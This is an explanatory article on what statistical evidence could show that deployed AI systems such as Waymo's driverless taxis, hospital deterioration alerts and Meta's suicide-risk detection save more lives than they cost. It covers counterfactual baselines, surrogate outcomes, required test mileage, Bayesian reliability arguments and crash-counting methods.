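# What evidence could show that a deployed AI system saves more lives than it costs

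## What a claim of net lives saved says

The people who run driverless taxis, hospital software that warns when patients are deteriorating, and programs that search social media for signs of suicide risk say these systems save lives. The systems also make errors that can kill people. *Net lives saved* accounts for both effects. It is the number of deaths that would have occurred without the system minus the number that occur with it, for the same people, activity and period.

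Good records are enough to count the deaths that occur with the system in use, but the deaths that would have occurred without it have to be estimated. Statisticians call what would have happened without the system the *counterfactual*. Crash statistics, clinical trials and accident reconstructions are different ways of estimating it, and much of the disagreement over whether a given system saves lives is about that estimate.

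### Deaths prevented, caused and moved

A system may lower the total number of deaths and still kill people who would otherwise have lived. Net lives saved is therefore the number of deaths the system prevents minus the number it causes.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 5 deaths over a billion miles on which human drivers would have had 12. Three of the five people would have died with a human driving too, perhaps because a speeding truck ran a red light and no driver could have avoided it. The other two died in crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

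| | Dies with the fleet | Survives with the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Dies with human drivers | 3 | 9 |
| Survives with human drivers | 2 | everyone else |

So the fleet prevented 9 deaths and caused 2, for a net of 7, which is also 12 minus 5. These numbers are invented, but the 12 is close to the real American figure. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) puts the toll of human driving at more than 36,000 deaths a year. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, gives national mileage for 2022 as 3.2 trillion on its safety page. Dividing deaths by miles gives a little over 11 deaths per billion miles.

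Deaths can also move from one group of people to another. Suppose the nine people saved were all car occupants and the two extra dead were both pedestrians. Then seven deaths were avoided and two moved from occupants to pedestrians. Each moved death is counted in the table once as prevented and once as caused, so it cancels out of the net. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives a more extreme hypothetical, in which total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If there were 12 deaths to begin with, 2 of them pedestrians, there would now be 6, 4 of them pedestrians. The net figure would be six lives saved, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

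This can happen without a malfunction. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a car travelling between a large truck and a small car. If the car's software maximises net safety, it steers slightly closer to the small car, because a collision on that side would probably be less severe overall. The people in the small car take on extra risk without being asked.

### What an observer sees

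An observer of the fleet sees five deaths but cannot tell that two of them were avoidable. The nine people the fleet saved don't know that it saved them.

The 12 has to come from another source, usually the record of human drivers. If drivers in the same area had 1,200 deaths over 100 billion miles, their *rate* was 12 deaths per billion miles, and multiplying that by the fleet's one billion miles gives the 12. The miles are the *exposure*, the amount of use over which harm could have occurred. In a hospital, the exposure would be the number of patients treated.

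The exposure has to match in kind as well as in amount. Waymo limits its published comparison with human drivers to surface streets because it has driven few miles on freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with freeway construction zones. Even a good surface-street result does not show how safe the cars are on freeways.

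The *human baseline*, the rate of harm under the human performance used for comparison, is also a choice. Waymo uses everyone who drives in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted drivers. Engineers say a driverless car has a "positive risk balance" when its death rate is lower than that of comparable human-driven cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that one could instead compare with unimpaired drivers only. If unimpaired drivers would have had 8 deaths on the billion miles, the same fleet's net saving falls from 7 to 3.

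Even with a perfect baseline, the net figure of 7 is much easier to know than the 9 deaths prevented and the 2 caused. If the fleet caused *c* deaths, it must have prevented 7 + *c*, and *c* could be anything from 0 to 5. Five people would die whether the fleet prevented seven deaths and caused none or prevented twelve and caused five. Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that for two-valued outcomes such as survival, such a range is generally the best that data can give. Neither unlimited data nor a randomised experiment would reduce it to a single number, because no experiment can observe the same person both with and without the system. The exact number harmed is knowable only if, within each group that the data distinguish, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the two options.

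More detailed records can narrow the range, though. Suppose 11 of the 12 expected deaths were for city streets and 1 for freeways, but the fleet had 2 deaths on streets and 3 on freeways. Chance aside, the fleet must then have caused at least 2 deaths on freeways and prevented at least 9 on streets.

Chance can noticeably change counts this small. A fleet whose long-run rate was exactly 5 deaths per billion miles might have 3 deaths in one billion and 8 in the next. A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, and for five observed deaths it runs from about 1.6 to 11.7. Even if the human drivers' rate of 12 is exact, the top of that range is only just below it. The net saving per billion miles could be anything from a fraction of one life to about ten.

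*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. If the true rates are 5 deaths per billion miles for the fleet and 12 for human drivers, a study of a billion miles has roughly a 62% chance of recording few enough deaths to rule out the human rate. A study of a hundred million miles has no chance. Human drivers would average 1.2 deaths over that distance and would have none about three times in ten, so even zero fleet deaths would not rule out the human rate.

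Researchers usually get around this by measuring a *surrogate outcome*, a more frequent event used in place of death. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths and instead reports crashes with "serious injury or worse". That category includes deaths because a technology that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would look safe if researchers counted only the injuries. Using any surrogate requires assuming that deaths fall in proportion to it, which may be wrong. Suppose human drivers would have had 200 serious injuries over the billion miles and the fleet had 40, a drop of 80%. Applying the same drop to the 12 deaths expected with human drivers predicts 2.4 deaths for the fleet, but it had 5.

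That leaves *attribution*, or deciding which deaths and avoided deaths are due to the system. The net of 7 can be calculated without it, but it is needed to name the two people a human driver would have spared. Attribution can be hard in practice. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police accounts in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts every crash in which one of its moving vehicles makes contact, whoever was at fault, so a death like this would be counted among the fleet's deaths even though another car hit the man first.

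The opposite error is possible too. Two months earlier, DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, described body camera video of a deputy constable who had to manually drive an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. If such a delay ever led to a death, no crash count would include it.

### Three systems and what their operators record

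A driverless taxi replaces a human driver. Its operator records crashes by severity, and most of them kill nobody. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people avoided injuries they otherwise would have sustained". The company had estimated how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, subtracted its own, and assumed at least one injured person per crash. The 841 is therefore a net figure, like the 7 in the example, rather than a gross figure like the 9. "At least" is defensible, since a system cannot have prevented fewer harms than its net figure. But the announcement does not give the number of people who were hurt and would not have been with a human driver.

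Hospital warning software, such as the widely available Epic Deterioration Index, assists clinicians. The index recalculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When the score enters the highest band, the software alerts a rapid response team, and people decide what to do. Researchers can count deaths directly in this setting. At a New Jersey hospital group, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the group introduced the system. An earlier interview in Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported that the group "estimates it has saved about 100 lives".

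The hospitals trained staff and rebuilt their alert procedures as well as introducing the software, and the study's senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, credited "the partnership around the algorithm". *Counterfactual harm* (2022) distinguishes total from direct benefit, using a drug trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. The drug's total benefit is the difference in outcomes between the two groups, and its direct benefit is what remains after allowing for the difference in care. If the estimate of a hundred lives is right, the whole programme saved them, and a hospital that bought only the score should not expect the same result.

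Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to find posts that may signal suicide or self-injury and rank them by urgency. A human reviewer then decides whether to alert the emergency services, who can visit the person. Meta's page *Suicide prevention* describes these visits as "actions which have saved lives" but gives no number. Its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals in 2025 and announces plans to extend the practice to conversations with its chatbot. Referrals are a less direct measure of deaths than serious injuries are. Some of the people visited would have lived anyway, and some may have died later. Meta has published no equivalent of either the 12 or the 5 in the fleet example.

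A person whom an ambulance crew finds in the middle of an attempt may well owe their life to the referral, but it is hard to get from such cases to a total number of lives saved.

### Three strengths of claim

The weakest version of the claim is that a system produces fewer harmful events per unit of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made this kind of claim in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which reports that the cars' crash rate per mile was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Even a well-supported finding like this may not show how many lives were saved, because most of the avoided crashes might have been minor.

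A claim that there were fewer *deaths* is stronger. RWJBarnabas's hundred lives and the 7 are both claims of this kind. Such a claim needs either a count of deaths large enough to rule out chance or a surrogate whose link to deaths somebody has checked. It also needs a believable account of what would have happened to the same people without the system.

The strongest claim is that fewer people die in society as a whole, once changed behaviour and rare catastrophes are counted. Cheap, pleasant rides may lead people to travel more. At 5 deaths per billion miles, the fleet would have to drive 2.4 billion miles in place of the original billion before its deaths rose back to 12. Waymo argues on its safety page that, with crash rates more than 80% lower, travel would have to grow by over 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates the growth needed. At a rate 80% lower, each mile carries a fifth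 of the risk, so travel would have to grow fivefold.

How riders would otherwise have traveled is therefore probably a bigger concern than extra travel. If 300 million of the fleet's billion miles came from people who would otherwise have taken a train, at almost no risk, the counterfactual deaths would drop from 12 to 8.4. With the same five actual deaths, the net saving would drop from 7 to 3.4.

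Behaviour could shift in the other two cases as well. An alert that brings a response team to one bed takes it away from another. Daniel Reidenberg, who heads a suicide prevention charity, argues on Meta's page that when people voice their distress, friends and family get the chance to step in. If some users stopped doing so for fear of a police visit, friends and family would have fewer chances to help, and a count of referrals would not include that loss.

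*Tail risk*, the risk from very rare events that kill very many people at once, is harder still. Human drivers make separate mistakes, whereas every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one bad update could make them all fail together (a *correlated failure*). If each billion miles carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that kills 10,000 people, the fault would add an average of 10 deaths per billion miles. That is more than the 7 the fleet saves, so the system would cause more deaths than it prevents. Yet about 999 of every 1,000 fleets with this defect would finish their first billion miles with a record no different from that of a fleet without it.

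## How much use is needed before deaths can be compared

A hundred million death-free miles are too few to show that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers. The distance needed depends on the human death rate, how much safer the fleet is, and how large a chance of error people will accept. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, gives estimates of these distances, and most later arguments about driverless mileage start from its figures.

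### The road-test arithmetic

Kalra and Paddock used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for 2013. The rate reached 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the first-half rate is usually lower than the full-year rate. So 1.09 is still a fair figure for American driving.

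Suppose the fleet kills nobody. If it were exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance of getting through one mile without a death would be R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through n miles would be R multiplied by itself n times. That chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it is down to 5%, an observer can reject the idea that the fleet is no better than human drivers with a confidence level C of 95%. The distance is

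n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

which comes to 275 million miles. The choice of 95% matters a good deal. At 99% the distance is 422 million miles. At 50%, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, it is 64 million.

Any large fleet will eventually kill someone, and the calculation must then allow for chance variation in the number of deaths. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96√x either side of the count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of it. Estimating the death rate to within 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

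Showing that the fleet is *better* than human drivers is a different task. Write H for the human rate and λ for the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ × (z / (H − λ))²

where z is 1.645 for a test that wrongly passes a human-level fleet 5% of the time. If the fleet is really 20% safer, n is about 5 billion miles. Even then the fleet has only an even chance of passing, because the formula puts the expected result right on the borderline. Raising the statistical power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which brings the distance to 11 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 518 years. For a fleet only 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion miles.

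Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Part of that conclusion is now out of date. No company had a test fleet of a hundred cars in 2016, but Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. However, it drove most of those miles while carrying paying passengers or going to pick them up, so they came after release rather than before it.

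The distance needed falls steeply as the improvement grows. A fleet that is 80% safer has a gap between H and λ four times as wide as a fleet that is 20% safer. The formula squares the gap, which cuts the distance by a factor of 16, and the safer fleet's rate is a quarter as high, which cuts the distance by another factor of 4. Together these reduce it by a factor of 64, from about 11 billion miles to 177 million.

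That answer can't be right. A fleet with no deaths at all needs 275 million miles, so no fleet can pass in 177 million.

### Counting a handful of deaths

Kalra and Paddock recommend their approximation only when the expected count is above about 30. A fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers would average 0.4 deaths over 177 million miles and would usually have none. With x = 0 deaths, the interval of 1.645√x has no width, so by this formula a single death-free mile would count as proof. Human drivers would also have no deaths over 177 million miles about 15% of the time.

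Much of the error comes from one step. The formula takes its chance variation from the fleet's low rate throughout. But the question of whether a human-level fleet could have produced the same record depends on the variation around the *human* rate, which is larger. A version that uses each rate where it belongs is

n = ((1.645√H + 0.842√λ) / (H − λ))²

It gives 586 million miles for a fleet that is 80% safer, and raises the figure for a 20% improvement only from 11 billion miles to 13 billion.

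With so few deaths there is no need to approximate. The Poisson distribution gives the exact probability of each count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If human drivers would average μ deaths over some distance, the chance that they have k or fewer is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/k!)

For each k, we can find the μ at which this chance is exactly 5%, then divide it by the human rate to get the number of miles.

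| Deaths in the fleet | Human deaths expected over the distance | Miles needed to rule out the human rate | Chance of passing if the fleet is 80% safer | Chance of passing if it is 50% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 93% | 46% |

To pass at 578 million miles, a fleet must have two deaths or fewer. That is the shortest distance in the table at which a fleet 80% safer than human drivers has a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer. For the same chance, a fleet that is 50% safer needs about 1.8 billion miles, where the limit is 12 deaths.

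More driving can lower the chance of passing. Between 275 and 435 million miles, a fleet passes only if it has no deaths, which becomes less likely with every extra mile. For the fleet that is 80% safer, the chance of passing falls from 55% to 39% over that range, then rises to 75% once one death is allowed. A single analysis is therefore best planned for one of the distances in the table.

The table follows Kalra and Paddock in putting the whole 5% chance of error on the side where the fleet looks safer than it is. A standard 95% confidence interval, like the one from 1.6 to 11.7 for the invented fleet with five deaths, leaves 2.5% at each end. With the stricter 2.5% limit, the table's four distances become 338, 511, 663 and 804 million miles.

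Kalra and Paddock mention a *non-inferiority* test, which requires less driving because it checks only whether the fleet is worse than human drivers by more than some margin. For example, 137 million miles without a death could rule out a fatality rate twice that of human drivers. That might be enough for a cautious regulator to allow more driving, but it would not show that the fleet saves lives overall.

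Comparing events that are more common than deaths also takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock's requirement falls from 11 billion miles for deaths to 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo has driven more than 161 million miles, which is the main reason the debate over surrogate outcomes centers on injuries.

### The size of the human record

All these distances are calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock say that this is the best case, and that a test allowing for uncertainty in both death rates would need more miles. For deaths on American roads, the increase is tiny.

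If the fleet and the human drivers have the same death rate, the chance that any given death in the combined data happened in the fleet's miles equals the fleet's share of the total mileage. Each death can therefore be treated as a toss of a weighted coin, and Waymo uses an exact test of this kind for the intervals on its published percentage reductions. Compared with a human record of 1,090 deaths in 100 billion miles, a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show a lower death rate, the same as if the human rate were known exactly. Compared with 109 deaths in 10 billion miles, it needs 279 million. The requirement reaches 316 million only when the human record is as small as 11 deaths in about a billion miles.

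The relative uncertainty of a ratio of two death rates is roughly the square root of (1/fleet deaths + 1/human deaths). With three deaths in the fleet and the 36,640 that NHTSA estimates for the whole country in 2025, the two terms are 0.33 and 0.00003. Another century of human crash data would not noticeably improve the comparison, while three more deaths in the fleet would halve the larger term.

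The choice of human record matters far more than its size. NHTSA puts the 2025 fatality rate at 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico. A fleet with no deaths would need 637 million miles to show a lower rate than Rhode Island's and 188 million to show a lower rate than New Mexico's. It would need 217 million for the 2021 national rate and 294 million for the early 2026 national rate. A company could therefore change the result by choosing different human data, though collecting more of it would not make the result certain.

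Hospitals face the opposite situation. Deaths are common enough to count, but there is no outside record of tens of thousands of deaths among the same kind of patients under the same care. A trial therefore has to measure both groups itself. For a comparison of two proportions, p₁ without the software and p₂ with it, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

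This calculation uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because medical trials usually test for harm as well as benefit. One randomised trial of medical AI found mortality of 4.3% without the system and 3.6% with it. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power, a trial needs about 12,150 patients in each group. About 522 patients would die in the group without the system and 437 in the group with it.

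If the hospital knew the 4.3% rate exactly, as Kalra and Paddock assume for human driving, about 6,300 patients with the software would be enough. The need for a comparison group therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the patients required. Using last year's patients as the benchmark would avoid recruiting that group, but the result would then depend on whether they are comparable to the patients treated with the software.

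Smaller effects require more patients here too. If the software cut mortality by half as much, from 4.3% to 3.95%, the trial would need about 50,700 patients in each group. A large hospital group could still enrol that many, whereas no test fleet could have driven 11 billion miles.

### New versions, clustered deaths and repeated looks

The formulas assume a fixed death rate, deaths that happen independently of one another, and a single analysis at a distance chosen in advance. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a deployed AI system.

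The assumption of a fixed rate is the hardest to defend. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, has called the RAND calculation dated for this reason. Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) wrote in a message to a mailing list of safety engineers that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience", as does every change in the driving environment.

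How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose a fleet passes the test at 711 million miles with three deaths, after running many versions of its software. This shows that the average death rate across those versions, weighted by mileage, is lower than the human rate. That average is the right quantity for estimating how many lives the fleet has saved so far, but it may not be the right one for deciding whether to put the current version in ten thousand more cars. If the newest version drove only the last 40 million miles and was twice as deadly as a human driver, there would still be about a 42% chance that it had killed nobody, and the fleet's total would not reveal the problem.

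Because updates generally improve software, the pooled record probably understates, on average, how safe the current version is. But this can't be relied on for any one update. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no upper limit to how bad the new one might be. They also show how to estimate the chance of another success from a record of past ones. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and one starts out knowing nothing about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty safe updates in a row, there would still be a chance of about 1 in 22 that the next one is not safe. Being sure that those twenty were safe would also take hundreds of millions of miles on each.

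Makers of bridges and engines get around this by changing one part at a time and testing that part, but a retrained network has no separate parts to test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to writing safety arguments, concludes that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component probably cannot support a reliability claim for a later one, because nobody can explain what changed. The guide does allow for other evidence gathered before road testing.

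Engineers have also tried to estimate software's current reliability by recording how long it runs between failures as they remove faults, then fitting a curve and extrapolating the trend. Littlewood and Strigini show such data for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less.

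In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied the same method to an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program had lowered its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Assuming the trend would hold indefinitely, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

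For driverless cars, the obvious trend to extrapolate is in *disengagements*, when a human safety driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The same group later recommended using these models to plan test programmes but warned against basing safety decisions on them.

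The assumption that deaths are independent also fails, because a single fault can cause several. If deaths came in pairs, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would average 1.5 fatal events over 275 million miles instead of 3. Its chance of recording no deaths over that distance would be 22% rather than 5%, so a record without deaths would give 78% confidence instead of 95%. The evidence gets weaker as the number of deaths a single fault can cause rises. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents a method that drops the assumption, but such methods can't replace missing data on how failures cluster.

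Hospital deaths also cluster by ward, since patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and infections. Trials of alert software often have to assign whole wards, because staff who see alerts for one patient will probably behave differently towards the next. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 200 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the number needed in each group rises from 12,150 to about 36,300.

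Checking a death count repeatedly raises the chance of a false claim of success. Suppose a company announced success the first time its count passed any row of the table above. If its cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, it would have a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles, and further chances at 435, 578 and 711 million. By 711 million miles, its overall chance of having announced a success would be about 11%, more than double the error rate it would quote. Waymo's regular updates to its safety page are good practice, and this problem hardly matters for its injury figures, where the gap between its cars and human drivers is very wide. But it would matter for a first claim about deaths. A company can avoid the problem by fixing the dates of its analyses in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one.

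### Evidence from before the first mile

The problem arose before driverless cars, when Airbus advertised flight-control software in the 1980s with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Strigini (2025) recalls that his colleague Bev Littlewood began asking at the time, "how exactly did you turn that requirement into a claimed fact?"

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Ten thousand units running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is far too few for a precise estimate.

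Driving is a much easier case. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate is roughly 3 per 10 million hours, which Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. A fleet 80% safer would just reach what they call *ultrareliability*, fewer than one failure per 10 million hours. A big fleet can collect enough evidence to test for a death rate at or somewhat below the human one, but each further gain in safety is harder to demonstrate.

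Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned before the test, and updates it on the results. By this reasoning, an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then watches it run for some period without failing, should give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again. So 275 million death-free miles justify 95% confidence that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers, but only even odds that it will go another 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would have a 1 in 20 chance of covering that distance without a death. Anyone who wants to believe in much higher reliability than the test period can show must have believed in it already, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

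Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held, though they denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could prove. Faster computers had made it easier to run many simulated tests. But once a system has passed a billion simulated trials, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are right, rather than whether the sample is large enough.

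*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many miles of driving a prior can replace when assessing driverless cars. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial prior from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. The method then considers every complete prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If there have been no deaths so far, that prior puts the remaining 10% on cars that are just as deadly as human drivers, because they take more miles without a death to rule out than deadlier cars do.

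Write θ for the assessor's prior confidence, ε for the target rate and p for the rate to rule out. The death-free miles needed for 95% confidence then come to approximately

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds corresponding to 95%. With θ at 90% the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ at 10% it is 476 million. At 50% it is 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. And at 95% it is zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was supposed to provide.

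That last case is a warning about the others. The 69 million miles only moved the assessor from 90% to 95% confidence. Nearly all the confidence was there before the first mile, so the result is only as good as the grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a separate safety monitor, a simple subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means because it doesn't use machine learning. This seems a reasonable hope for faults that the monitor can catch. It is harder to see what would justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement over human drivers, when much of the danger comes from crashes that other people start.

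With a strong prior, the first death also greatly increases the mileage required. Under the same theorem with θ at 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the ordinary table. The prior allowed for the car being almost perfect, with a death rate as low as one per thousand trillion miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so the assessor takes it as strong evidence for the alternative. If the assessor could argue that no real car is more than about a thousand times safer than a human driver, the requirement would drop to roughly 710 million miles. That limit makes practically no difference when there are no deaths.

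If the assessor's only prior belief is that the car probably meets the target rate, no amount of death-free driving will justify confidence that it does better than the target.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated how many miles a new version would need. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor believes with some probability that the new version is no worse. If that probability is 100%, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99%, it needs 19 million death-free miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has the benefit of the 90% prior and has only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse.

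Unless the assessor is certain that the update did not make the system less safe, a very long clean record for the old version eventually *increases* the miles that the new one needs. The better the old version looks, the easier it is to believe that the update made things worse. In the least favourable case, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is only as safe as a human driver.

If each software update had to be validated separately, an operator that updates every week would need 19 million death-free miles per week even in the 99% case. Much therefore depends on the argument that an update is harmless, and on the grounds for that argument. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. An assessor may have good grounds in that case for thinking that the new conditions are no more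 dangerous than the old. For a retrained neural network, the grounds would have to come from tests of that network.

Incomplete records can undermine a careful calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not in which way, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even with a detailed log, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

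## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to allow a comparison of their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. The harder problem is making sure that both rates include the same kind of crash.

### Four counts from four places

The calculation needs the fleet's crashes and miles, and the human drivers' crashes and miles.

Data on the fleet's crashes come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its *Standing General Order*. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names and covers crashes that happen while automation is engaged or within 30 seconds of its use. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or hits a pedestrian, cyclist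 or motorcyclist. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car did the striking. Until June 2025 the threshold was much lower, and companies reported cars that had scraped their undersides while turning into a parking lot.

The order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its own figures voluntarily, for miles without a human driver.

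Human crash counts come from state databases of police reports, and human mileage comes from government traffic estimates. Waymo limits both to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. It cannot also weight by time of day, since the traffic estimates are annual averages.

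The order also covers crashes that an automated car contributes to without touching anyone, for example by braking and causing two other cars to collide. Waymo leaves these out of its comparison because police databases do not list untouched vehicles for human drivers either. This treats both groups the same way, but if driverless cars cause such crashes more often than people do, the comparison will not show it.

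People often don't report crashes to the police, whereas a company that hides one risks a federal penalty. A federal estimate puts the unreported share of human injury crashes at 32%. At that rate, the true number is the police count divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Waymo applies this correction in its injury comparison, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%, and the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided would fall to about 513.

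The correction is reasonable, since Waymo's count includes minor and alleged injuries. But the 32% is a national figure without a confidence interval, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct for under-reporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries. Human drivers probably fail to report some of those crashes too, so these two comparisons may slightly understate the fleet's advantage.

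### One crash, two vehicles

A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and mixing the two units can reverse a comparison of crash rates. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. If a driverless car drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, the fleet has one crash per 100 miles. The driverless car appears twice as dangerous, although each of the three vehicles crashed once in 100 miles.

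The crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers should both be measured in *crashed vehicles* per mile. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the first figure as the human baseline would make a fleet that drove exactly like people appear to crash about 78% more often than they do.

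Counting vehicles rather than crashes becomes less suitable as a fleet grows. If Waymo's cars often met one another in traffic, an avoided collision between two of them would be counted twice. This hardly matters while they are a small share of traffic.

Neither unit is a count of people. The order's reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurt four people looks the same as a crash that hurt one. Calculating net lives saved requires the number of people killed, which crash rates don't give directly.

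### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's September 2026 update covers its 271.3 million driverless miles. It gives percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, from which readers can calculate the underlying crash counts.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
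| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo's count is only three, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

Crash classification is a bigger concern for that row. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. If it cannot get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, which would still be a very large improvement.

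The results have been stable. Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% for the same three outcomes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94%, 82% and 82% at 220 million miles. Some of this stability is expected, because each update includes all the earlier miles. But if the reduction in injury crashes had been only 75% over the latest 100 million miles, the pooled figure would have fallen to about 79%.

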